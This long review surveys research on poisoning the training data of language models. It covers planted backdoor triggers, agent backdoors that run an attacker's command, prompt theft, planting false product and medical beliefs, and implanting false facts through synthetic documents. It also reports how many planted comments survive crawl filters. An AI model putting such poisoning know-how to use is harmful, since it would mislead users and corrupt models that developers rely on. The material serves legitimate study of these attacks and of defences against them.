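Producing gibberish is simple and mostly a nuisance. The research group described the backdoor as "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models" in a summary quoted in OODA Loop's *Researchers Find Just 250 Malicious Documents Can Leave LLMs Vulnerable to Backdoors*. Anthropic adds that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training, and that the number of malicious documents needed may not stay nearly constant for such behaviours.

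*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) provides evidence on this point. The group, which shares some members with the original study, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. The trigger was a rare string of characters in some models and file paths containing a particular company's name in others.

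In most runs, about half a million planted documents made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. At that proportion, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. Hu and colleagues also tried fixed numbers of documents, usually with about 25 tokens of training text per parameter. The table gives the same measure after all post-training, with one run per cell.

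| Model size and corpus | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | File path | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | File path | 0% | 0% | not tested |
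| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | File path | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The number of documents that was enough to produce gibberish had no effect here, and ten times as many had almost none. The rare string should be as complete a data void as the bracketed SUDO, so dominating a topic does not make every behaviour teachable with few documents. It is impossible to tell from these runs whether the required number stays constant as the corpus grows. The results for 50,000 documents show no trend, and repeated runs at the 0.1% dose gave anything from 3.8% to 20% for the same model and rare string.

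The file path also worked far better than the rare string, even though a company's name is common in ordinary text. The two triggers were tested in different kinds of requests, so this result is weaker evidence against the data void reading than it seems. The file paths appeared in setup requests, where running a command from elsewhere is a fairly natural step, while the rare string was inserted into unrelated tasks.

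Even the largest model, at 13 billion parameters, was small by current standards, and the largest corpus, at 260 billion tokens, was less than a twentieth the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues. Hu and colleagues used even smaller models, so their work doesn't extend the range, although their attack did get stronger with model size. At the 0.1% dose and with the file path, success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% across the three models, all trained on the same amount of text.

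Souly and colleagues note that the 72 models also never went through realistic post-training, and they describe the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it as inconclusive. They ran a small simulation of post-training on the models that switched to German, fine-tuning them on German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero in Pythia and, with about 100 such examples, to below 30% in GPT-3.5. But this fine-tuning targeted the exact behaviour that the backdoor produced, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't count on doing that.

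How well poisoning survives post-training evidently depends on what the attacker plants. Full post-training with clean data barely weakened the file path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents. Instruction tuning did more to weaken a planted preference between two named things in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in models about ten to twenty times larger.

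Finally, the trigger has to appear in the model's input, and hardly any user will type SUDO in angle brackets by accident. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could place the phrase on a web page, so that a model reading the page breaks down. Hu and colleagues use file paths as triggers, which could appear in a user's own request without any action by the attacker.

One forum reader saw a dilemma here, because a phrase that people really use will also be in the training data, where it competes with the planted text. Another reader in the thread pointed out that an attacker could choose strings that are rare but likely to come up, such as particular names and addresses. Those are ordinary data voids, and unlike an invented trigger, they may already have a few honest pages about them.

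## Pretraining experiments in which false text competes with true text

The trigger phrases in the gibberish experiments had little or no other text about them. Most falsehoods an attacker might want to spread are about real things, such as a rival's printers or a medical treatment, so the training data will also include what other people wrote about those things. Several experiments have put true and false text into the same training data. The planted text often has some effect, even on well-documented subjects, but the designs make it hard to tell whether the effect depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the topic.

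### Changing preferences with 0.1% of the corpus

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of Dolma each. In most runs, text planted at random positions made up 0.1% of these tokens, or 100 million. The researchers then gave the models realistic post-training, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

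The planted documents imitated conversations between a user and a chatbot. The team tried four goals, each in separate models:

- Gibberish. The model writes random characters after a trigger.
- Prompt theft. After a trigger, the model repeats its whole input, which might include private instructions.
- Jailbreaking. The model obeys harmful requests that contain a trigger.
- Belief manipulation. When a user compares two particular things, the model favours the one the attacker chose. This needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks.

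Only belief manipulation has to compete with ordinary text about a real subject. Zhang and colleagues picked 50 comparisons between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, for which they always promoted the wrong answer. They generated 50 questions about each comparison, put 40 into the training data with answers favouring their choice, and kept ten for testing. For each comparison, the attack succeeded if the model gave the answer they wanted a higher probability than its opposite.

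After post-training, the poisoned models consistently favoured the attacker's choice on more pairs than the clean models did, for both products and facts, but by no more than about 25 percentage points.

People have written a great deal about the Nile, so an attacker evidently doesn't have to dominate the wider subject to have some influence. But Zhang and colleagues did not count the competing text, and the count would depend on how broadly they defined the topic. If one model's planted text was divided equally among all 100 pairs, each pair got about a million tokens directly comparing its two items. Many pages give the length of the Nile, but few discuss whether the Yangtze is longer. The planted text could have been a small fraction of the text about the Nile and still nearly all of the text that answered the test questions.

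The paper also gives a much smaller figure, 0.001% of the corpus, but it applies only to making a model produce gibberish when a prompt contains a trigger. People could easily mistake it for the amount of text needed to change a belief. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, even after post-training. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. So the amount needed seems to lie between 100,000 and a million tokens, which fits the 420,000 or so that were enough in Souly and colleagues' later experiments.

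Zhang and colleagues did not test belief manipulation with less planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* varied the amount, using a 65-million-parameter model. Before instruction tuning, planted text shifted the model's preferences by 18.6 percentage points when it made up 0.1% of the corpus and by 3.0 points when it made up 0.001%. A hundredfold cut in planted text therefore reduced the effect only about sixfold.

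Prompt theft also persisted. In models larger than 604 million parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handcrafted request did. Jailbreaking failed, which Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) attributed in their preprint to safety training overwriting the backdoor. They corrected this in the published version, reporting that the models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training. Answering a harmful request coherently is harder than producing random characters, and the models may not have been good enough at conversation to learn it from so little text.

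The models were fairly weak because they had seen only about 5% of the data used for a full Olmo run. According to the preprint, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the original. A model that has learned the true answer poorly might be easier to mislead. But the team suggests that longer training makes poisoning more pronounced, so it isn't clear whether a full run would strengthen or weaken the result.

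Zhang and colleagues consider 0.1% of a corpus attainable. They argue that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia at the right moment. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the Olmo data, so tampering with it alone could reach 0.27% of the corpus. They treat share of the whole corpus as the obstacle. An attacker might need far less if the planted text only has to rival the corpus's other text about two brands of printer.

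### Medical misinformation

AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, summarizes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). According to the summary, even a small amount could lead to models that endanger patients.

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data raised harmful completions by 4.8% when researchers used adversarial prompts. It describes the process as cheap and technically simple.

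The misinformation may have made up much more than 0.001% of the text on its topic. If text about the targeted medical subjects made up 0.01% of a corpus, added misinformation equal to 0.001% of the corpus would be about 9% of the text on those subjects. If the subjects made up 1% of the corpus, it would be only about 0.1%.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks. This kind of attack changes a model's output on a few specific topics, and a benchmark, with its limited set of general questions, may not cover any of them. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in general ability between poisoned and clean models. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a later review, concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main safety signal and recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases.

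Alber and colleagues built a check like that to detect unsafe responses, using knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as a drug and the condition it treats. The check caught 91.9% of unsafe responses and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the proportion of unsafe responses caught with the proportion of flagged responses that were unsafe. Together, the two figures imply that about one in five flagged responses was a false alarm.

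That is useful for established medicine but would probably help less with a data void. A knowledge graph has no entry for an invented supplement like Ulvexa, so depending on its design, the screen would either let every claim about it through or flag them all, true and false alike.

### Consistent and random errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) avoided the problem of unknown competing text by generating the whole corpus. The corpus contained 5,000 maths problems, each with one correct and one wrong worked solution, so half of the training text about each problem was false.

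In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. A line that should end in 2*x* + 15 might end in 2*x* + 11, and the next problem would have some unrelated mistake. In another version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed a single false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. Krestnikov then measured how each model divided its probability between right and wrong:

- share of the correct solution = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(falseᵢ))

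The sum covers every wrong solution that the program could have generated for the problem. A model that only reproduces how often each solution appeared in its training data scores 50%. Other studies of contradictory data compare the correct answer with just one wrong answer, which can be misleading. If a model gives half of its probability to the correct answer and spreads the other half over ten wrong ones, the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer, even though the model is equally likely to be right or wrong.

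At 86 million parameters, correct solutions got 59.0% of the probability against random errors. Comparing each correct solution with the single error in the corpus would have given 77.6%. Smaller models showed no preference on this corpus, though the measure understates their scores. Models of all four sizes showed no preference for the truth over the consistent false rules. The correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and about half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent false rule.

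The result was similar for ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions (for example, "France" always became "Japan") and trained models on equal amounts of real and altered text. The models favoured the real paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

This matters for data voids because independent writers tend to make different errors. Ten careless local historians might give ten different wrong founding dates for Harrold-Oklaunion, but an attacker who wrote ten pages would give the same date in all of them. Correct answers have a modest advantage over scattered errors, but probably not over one author's consistent false claim. If that author wrote everything on the topic, the corpus contains no correct version for a model to learn.

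The one exception was a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. It lost to the truth, which got 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result. The first version of the paper argued that models favour true answers because those answers are easier to compress, but the current version withdraws the two experiments behind that argument.

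Another test suggests that a falsehood may do worse when it conflicts with other things the model reads. Krestnikov added checks that tied the problems to calculations in other areas, where the false rule would cause trouble. The correct solution then won 60.5% of pairs at 86 million parameters, compared with 51.4% without the checks. This result comes only from the one-to-one comparison, so it is weaker evidence. If it carries over to facts, census records and the histories of neighbouring towns would make a model somewhat less likely to learn a false date for a real town. There would be hardly any such protection against a false claim about Ulvexa, because almost nothing else depends on whether it is true.

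Krestnikov also changed the proportions, using the smallest model (3.5 million parameters) and a consistent false rule:

| False solutions as a share of all solutions | Pairs in which the model favoured the false one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

This result fits the idea that topic share matters when false text competes with true text. It doesn't show that the model exaggerates a majority, because a model that perfectly reproduced a 60/40 split in favour of false solutions would still favour the false solution in every pair. It also can't separate the effect of share from the effect of number, since a larger share of false solutions meant more false solutions and fewer correct ones.

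One of Krestnikov's tests comes closer to separating them. It kept one correct solution per problem and added one, two or four random errors. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share of the probability was 56.3% with one error, 44.9% with two and 36.1% with four. Adding false text therefore weakened the correct version even though all the correct text remained in the training data. Frequency alone would predict a steeper decline, from 50% to 33.3% to 20%. But the errors were inconsistent with each other, unlike the pages of a single attacker. And because training ran for a fixed number of steps, adding errors also reduced how often each correct solution appeared.

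### Style and agreement with other text

When a model is trained on equal amounts of two conflicting texts, their style can affect which one it favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. For example, one version would always be written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel, with five wordings of each. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on both versions and checked which details it assigned higher probability.

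The newspaper version won 63.9% of the time against a novel and 60.7% against social media. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. Correct spelling beat poor spelling 59.5% of the time. The model still favoured newspapers when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. Two Chinese models also favoured newspapers over social media, and in the Pythia family this preference grew with model size.

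Li and colleagues think that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers, A and B. For some people, they added extra biographies without a source, most of which agreed with group A. For other people, the model saw only one biography from each group. The more often group A had been in the majority for the first set of people, the more the model favoured group A's version for the second set.

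The same method removed the preference for newspapers when the extra biographies were evenly divided, and reversed it when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten.

So features unrelated to a planted page's topic may raise or lower its influence. If an attacker's pages read like text that is usually right elsewhere in the corpus, a few honest forum posts might have less influence than their number suggests. Conversely, a site that contradicts the majority on well-covered subjects might have less influence on obscure ones. These are extrapolations from experiments that fine-tuned models on invented biographies. The team did not test the explanation in pretraining because of the cost.

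The effects were also moderate. A preference of about 60% could matter when the two sides have similar amounts of text, but we can infer little from it about whether good style can make up for having a tenth as much text.

### Overwriting facts a model already knows

When developers continue pretraining an existing model on newer text, planted text competes with both the other new text and what the model learned earlier. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They continued training the models on a corpus consisting entirely of statements about 52 subjects, such as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit. Some statements gave the right answer, and others gave a plausible wrong one, in styles from encyclopaedia entries to forum posts.

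When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. When at least 90% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer more than 55% of the time, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. Typically another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version, so the false answer was not clearly more common than the true one when the new text was evenly split. Earlier training may have made the true answers slightly more likely, but Churina and colleagues did not isolate that effect.

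Topic share seems to matter here too, but the same limitation applies. Training always lasted 12,000 steps, so more false statements meant fewer true ones. Real updates also contain much unrelated text, which this corpus lacked.

Two results are hard to explain with simple theories of competition. First, facts about concrete, frequently mentioned things tended to shift more than specialised facts did. One would expect the opposite from the earlier finding that models most readily repeat a falsehood in the prompt when training has rarely covered the fact. Second, answers often stayed stable for long stretches and then switched suddenly. If that is typical, a small rise in planted text could have no visible effect in one case and a large effect in another, and an average across many facts would hide this.

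The intensive training also severely lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Benchmarks did not detect the medical misinformation, but they might well detect an update that is almost entirely misinformation.

### The experiment that is missing

The central claim about data voids is that planted text gains influence because so little else exists on the topic. No published pretraining study appears to have tested this directly by varying the amounts of planted and competing text separately. The near-constant-number experiments varied the planted text and the unrelated text but included no known competing text. Zhang and colleagues left the existing competing text unchanged. Krestnikov, like Churina and colleagues, changed the proportions by replacing true text with false text, so the amounts of both changed at once.

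Some indirect evidence supports each side. In the work on image generators, the number of planted pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the same thing, which favours topic share, though text may behave differently. Fine-tuning results suggest that the number of documents also has its own effect, with diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model accepted them 8% of the time with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

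A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could invent 320 people, towns and products, and write two conflicting accounts of each. They would randomly assign each subject *p* documents giving the first account and *c* documents giving the second, with *p* and *c* each set to 0, 10, 100 or 1,000. That gives 16 combinations with 20 subjects in each. Because the subjects are unrelated, a single training run could cover all the combinations. At 500 tokens per document, the invented text would total about 89 million tokens, less than 0.1% of a corpus the size of the one Zhang and colleagues used.

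The team would then repeat the run with the same model size and several times as much unrelated text, in order to vary the total number of documents, *N*. For the subjects with at least some text on both sides, they could fit the equation

- ln(*P*₁ / *P*₂) = *a* + *b* ln *p* − *k* ln *c* + *d* ln *N*

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two accounts. Each of the three explanations predicts different coefficients, with *b* above zero in every case:

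- If corpus share decides, then *d* = −*b* and *k* = 0. More unrelated text weakens the planted account, and competing text has no special effect.
- If only the number of planted documents matters, then *k* and *d* are both 0.
- If topic share decides, then *k* = *b* and *d* = 0. Ten documents against ten should have the same result as 1,000 against 1,000.

The answer could easily be a mixture, with topic share mattering only above some minimum number of documents. The equation is also too smooth to describe sudden switches like those in Churina and colleagues' models. The researchers would therefore need to look at individual subjects as well as averages.

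For a fair comparison, both accounts should appear in the same range of styles, given what Li and colleagues found, and each document should be worded differently so that deduplication doesn't change the number of documents. The test should also include some real but obscure subjects, because an invented town has no neighbours whose histories could contradict a false account. The team should measure the models again after post-training, which may weaken some effects more than others.

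The combinations with no competing documents would be especially useful to anyone trying to protect a topic. Comparing a model trained on 1,000 planted documents and no competing ones with a model trained on 1,000 planted documents and ten competing ones would show whether a few accurate pages make a real difference, or whether defenders need nearly as many pages as the attacker.

The test should also include pages that mention a subject without contradicting either account, such as directory listings, because these may not dilute planted text at all. In fine-tuning experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the clean number lists did not contradict the poisoned ones, and adding them made the backdoor stronger.

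## Fine-tuning experiments that teach a model a false fact

Researchers have fine-tuned existing models on tens of thousands of documents to study how many documents it takes to establish a false claim, and how much it matters whether the claim is believable. This takes much less compute than pretraining a separate model for every mix of planted and competing text. However, fine-tuning presents the false text last and in concentrated form, unlike web pages in a pretraining corpus.

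### How researchers implant a false fact

The usual way to teach a model a false fact is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test most thoroughly in *Believe It or Not*. They start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, including its background and consequences. A language model writes documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and then revises each one. The researchers train an existing chatbot to predict these documents, much as in pretraining, and then question it about the claim.

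In most runs they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages help to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The team tried 24 false claims, one per model, which fell into four groups:

| Group | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | None, because the training data ends before the supposed event |
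| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

### Repeating a claim and believing it

Slocum and colleagues count a model as believing a claim to the extent that the claim works like the model's genuine knowledge. They tested this in three ways:

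- Application. One set of documents gave 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, instead of 350°F. The researchers then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the claim.
- Defence. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked for its real opinion. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.
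- Internal signs. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones, and then applied them to the implanted claim.

The trained models applied and defended most of the claims outside the egregious group, and did so only slightly less often when warned about the false training. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't reduce this either. A model that started reasoning from one version of the facts switched to the other at most 10% of the time. Putting a false claim in the prompt instead of training on it worked much less well. The model used the claim in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

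Implanted beliefs were less robust when the claims were egregiously false. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those set after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five recent events set before it.

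A model's answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what it believes. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it still assigned the right answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

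They also implanted false outcomes for 12 news events, using two kinds of dataset. They generated one with a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, and the other with a model given a coherent account of a world where it had happened. According to a probe, most models trained on the coherent account represented the false outcome as truer than the real one, while those trained on bare assertions kept more of the original fact. The models that kept the most of the original fact were also the most likely to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Such answers might alert a developer, but a planted story with plenty of consistent detail would produce fewer of them.

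Even a well-learned claim may have little effect on what a model does. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe this as one of the biggest obstacles in their work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their models could recall the implanted information when asked directly, but often did not use it in relevant tasks. If planted web text works the same way, a model might repeat a false claim about Ulvexa when a parent asks about Ulvexa, but not when the parent asks for general advice on supplements.

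### Plausibility as a limit

The probability a model assigns to a claim before training predicts fairly well whether training will implant it. Slocum and colleagues measured this as the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, it explained around 60% of the variation in most measures of success. The model's own plausibility ratings, from 1 to 10, predicted success much less well.

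This suggests that data voids should be easy targets, since the model has learned nothing that contradicts the claim. The results for events after the cutoff support that less strongly than they appear to. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was usually that the event had not happened. The model already tended to favour that version before fine-tuning, so there was little for fine-tuning to change.

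Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared new and contradictory facts more directly. They taught models 2,000 facts and then another 1,000 that were either new to the model or contradicted what it knew. Some of the facts were about invented people, such as Sylvan Myrthil, whose mother tongue is Sylvan. When the researchers updated all the parameters, the models needed twice as many passes through the data to learn contradictory facts as to learn new ones, so the lack of prior knowledge gave only a modest advantage.

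Training the models on contradictory facts also destroyed much of their unrelated knowledge, while training on new facts did little damage. This may not hold for current systems, because Clemente and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which were already several years old and have at most 6 billion parameters, and usually taught them 1,000 contradictions at once.

Surprising text can spill over into unrelated answers in larger models too, though less drastically. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted one short text at a time into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight samples each. After learning a passage that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also described polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Across 1,320 texts, spillover was substantial when the original model had given the key word a probability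 below roughly one in a thousand, and very small above that. An attacker who inserts a bizarre claim therefore runs some risk of causing odd answers elsewhere, which someone might notice.

### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the specific errors. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The original model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them, so it evidently did not use that ability while learning from them.

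One version did work, in which the researchers trained the model on conversations with an instruction that labeled the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claim as true. They suspect the model had learned the falsehood as part of a role.

This result suggests that labelling bad pages may not protect a topic. An archive that reprints a hoax in full under a warning might do more to teach a model the hoax than to correct it. The experiment did not test ordinary fact-checks, which differ because they mostly explain what is true.

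### The number and variety of documents

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. At 10,000, belief in the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff was high, at least on simple questions, while belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more documents. These counts are far higher than the 250 documents that taught Souly and colleagues' models to write gibberish, but the documents here had to override what the model had already learned, and the training set-ups were very different.

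The number of different documents mattered less than the amount of training. When the team repeated a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps, belief in the plausible claims stayed as strong. For one egregious claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%. An attacker on the web couldn't count on this kind of repetition, because deduplication removes copies.

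With the total fixed at 40,000, a model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on many kinds of document, but it was much worse at applying the claim to related matters. If a false claim exists only as one press release reworded by many sites, a model trained on it may therefore repeat the claim when asked, with little change to its other answers.

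The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered. Replacing fictional experts with famous ones, or removing all the experts, made no difference, and plainer language lowered belief a little on some tests. Li and colleagues did find a preference for newspapers, but their training data contained two conflicting accounts, while here all the documents agreed. Style may matter mainly when documents conflict.

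*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to train a single model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and then tested it on 80 other claims that it saw only in the prompt. Some of the paper's figures look like another dose curve, but the previous section was wrong to treat them as one.

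| Documents per trained fact | Accepted the new claim | Accepted it without citing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

The paper's text gives 8% as the result for one document per fact, but its table gives 8% for the untrained model. Either way, the curve flattens, with only four percentage points added between 100 documents and 500. The curve measures a general habit of accepting tagged claims, which depended more on the number of different facts in training. With 100 documents per fact, the rate on simple questions was 65% with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000.

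The table doesn't show how well the model learned the 40 facts themselves, so we can't tell from it whether the 500th page about Ulvexa adds anything. When Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model to believe one particular fact, they used 10,000 documents, the top of the range where belief appeared in Slocum and colleagues' tests.

### Changing the ratio of false to true statements

Of these fine-tuning and continued-pretraining studies, Churina and colleagues' study comes closest to testing topic share, because they varied how much of the new text about each subject was false. False answers became more common as that proportion rose from 10% to 50%, 90% and 100%.

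Many answers matched neither version, and the pattern is clearer without them. At a ratio of 10%, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false and 64% correct answers, so about 11% of the answers that matched either version were false. At 50%, that share was between 36% and 51%, based on the reported ranges, and at 90% or more it was roughly three quarters or higher. The answers followed the proportions in the new text fairly closely, as they would if a version's share of the text on a topic determines what the model answers.

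Churina and colleagues tested four widely spaced ratios, which could hardly locate a threshold, and they did not find one. In the detailed results, most answers flipped only at ratios of 90% or more, although the abstract gives the impression that 50% is enough. The sudden switches they describe happened during training at a fixed ratio, so they are not evidence of a tipping point in topic share.

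The models could also generate justifications for the false facts they had learned. Early in training, one produced the explanation that helium has atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. Later the false answers remained, but the explanations broke down into repetition. This damage was probably caused more by the narrowness of the training material than by its falsity. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on true statements eventually lost 0.15 to 0.17 points on the HellaSwag commonsense test, which is scored from 0 to 1. The poisoned models of the same size averaged 0.12 to 0.16 points below the original. The losses were therefore similar at this size, although Churina and colleagues consider the loss without poison much milder.

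The false answers carried over only partly to Russian, where the models gave unclear answers more often. Slocum and colleagues, using a much larger model, found that belief was as strong in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. A falsehood planted in English could therefore affect speakers of other languages, perhaps more so as models grow.

### Concentration and timing

In Slocum and colleagues' main runs, half of the documents were about a single false claim. If the same 20 million tokens were scattered through a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, they would make up about one token in 300,000. Souly and colleagues found that diluting fine-tuning data barely affected their backdoors, but there is less evidence about false facts. Slocum and colleagues found that adding more web text did not weaken belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*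 (2025), which used several of the same false facts, reports that adding unrelated text or removing documents affected the belief scores. Neither experiment diluted the false claims nearly as much as a real corpus would.

Timing may matter even more. The original Llama model had presumably been trained on far more than 40,000 recipes that call for an oven at 350°F, yet 40,000 late documents were enough to change its answer, so topic share over its whole training history can't have decided the outcome. A page in a pretraining corpus doesn't have the advantage of coming last, because the model trains on true and false pages in mixed order and then goes through post-training. However, false data doesn't always have to come late to affect a model. Krestnikov's models failed to filter out a consistent false rule even when they were trained on both the true and false versions from the start.

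Some early evidence suggests that a planted false fact can survive post-training. A commenter on Højmark and Scheurer's post reports that their own team inserted such documents into the training of Nemotron 3 120B, an open model, before instruction tuning instead of after it. The finished model reportedly still acted on the false information and was as capable as one that had never seen it. This order is closer to how planted text would reach a real chatbot, but the documents were still concentrated in one block near the end of training.

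Researchers could also use fine-tuning, which takes little compute, to try a first version of the experiment that varies planted and competing documents separately. None of these studies varied the two separately. Slocum and colleagues, for example, included no documents that defended the truth.

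## How much planted text survives filtering and later training

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the planted text directly into the training data. If someone can only publish on the web, a crawler has to collect the page, the text has to get through the developer's filters, and its effect on the model has to survive post-training. Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI measured much of this process in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), looking mainly at comments left on other people's web pages.

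### From a comment to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues break the inclusion probability into three factors:

- *P*(included) = *P*(the page takes comments) × *P*(text extraction keeps the comment) × *P*(the page passes the filters)

The estimates are 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, each a share of the pages that passed the previous step. Multiplied together, they give about 0.13%, or one page in 740.

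For the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of comment software. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead they took the stored copies, replaced existing comments with planted ones (a question and an answer, 37.5 words on average), and ran the text-extraction program that Olmo 3 uses. Of 100,000 crawled pages, about 2,440 would still carry a planted comment at this point. The pages then went through three filters from Olmo 3:

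- The rule-based filter, which looks for spam, odd lengths, symbols and repetition, removed 71% of the pages that reached it, leaving about 700.
- The English-only filter removed 60% of the remainder, leaving about 280.
- The quality filter scores each page with a trained classifier and compares the score with a cut-off for the page's topic. It removed 53% of what was left, so about 134 pages reached the corpus.

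All three filters judge the whole page, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the text around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. When the researchers had an AI model reword the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, the survival rate did not rise significantly.

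The 0.13% applies to a page picked at random from the crawl, but an attacker would choose which pages to target. Without the first factor, about 4% of successfully posted comments would reach the corpus. Posting them may be the harder part, since a separate count from the same crawl found that only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. That scan could not detect spam protection that runs on a website's own server, and a simulation on stored pages does not account for moderators deleting comments. The 3.4% is therefore an upper estimate.

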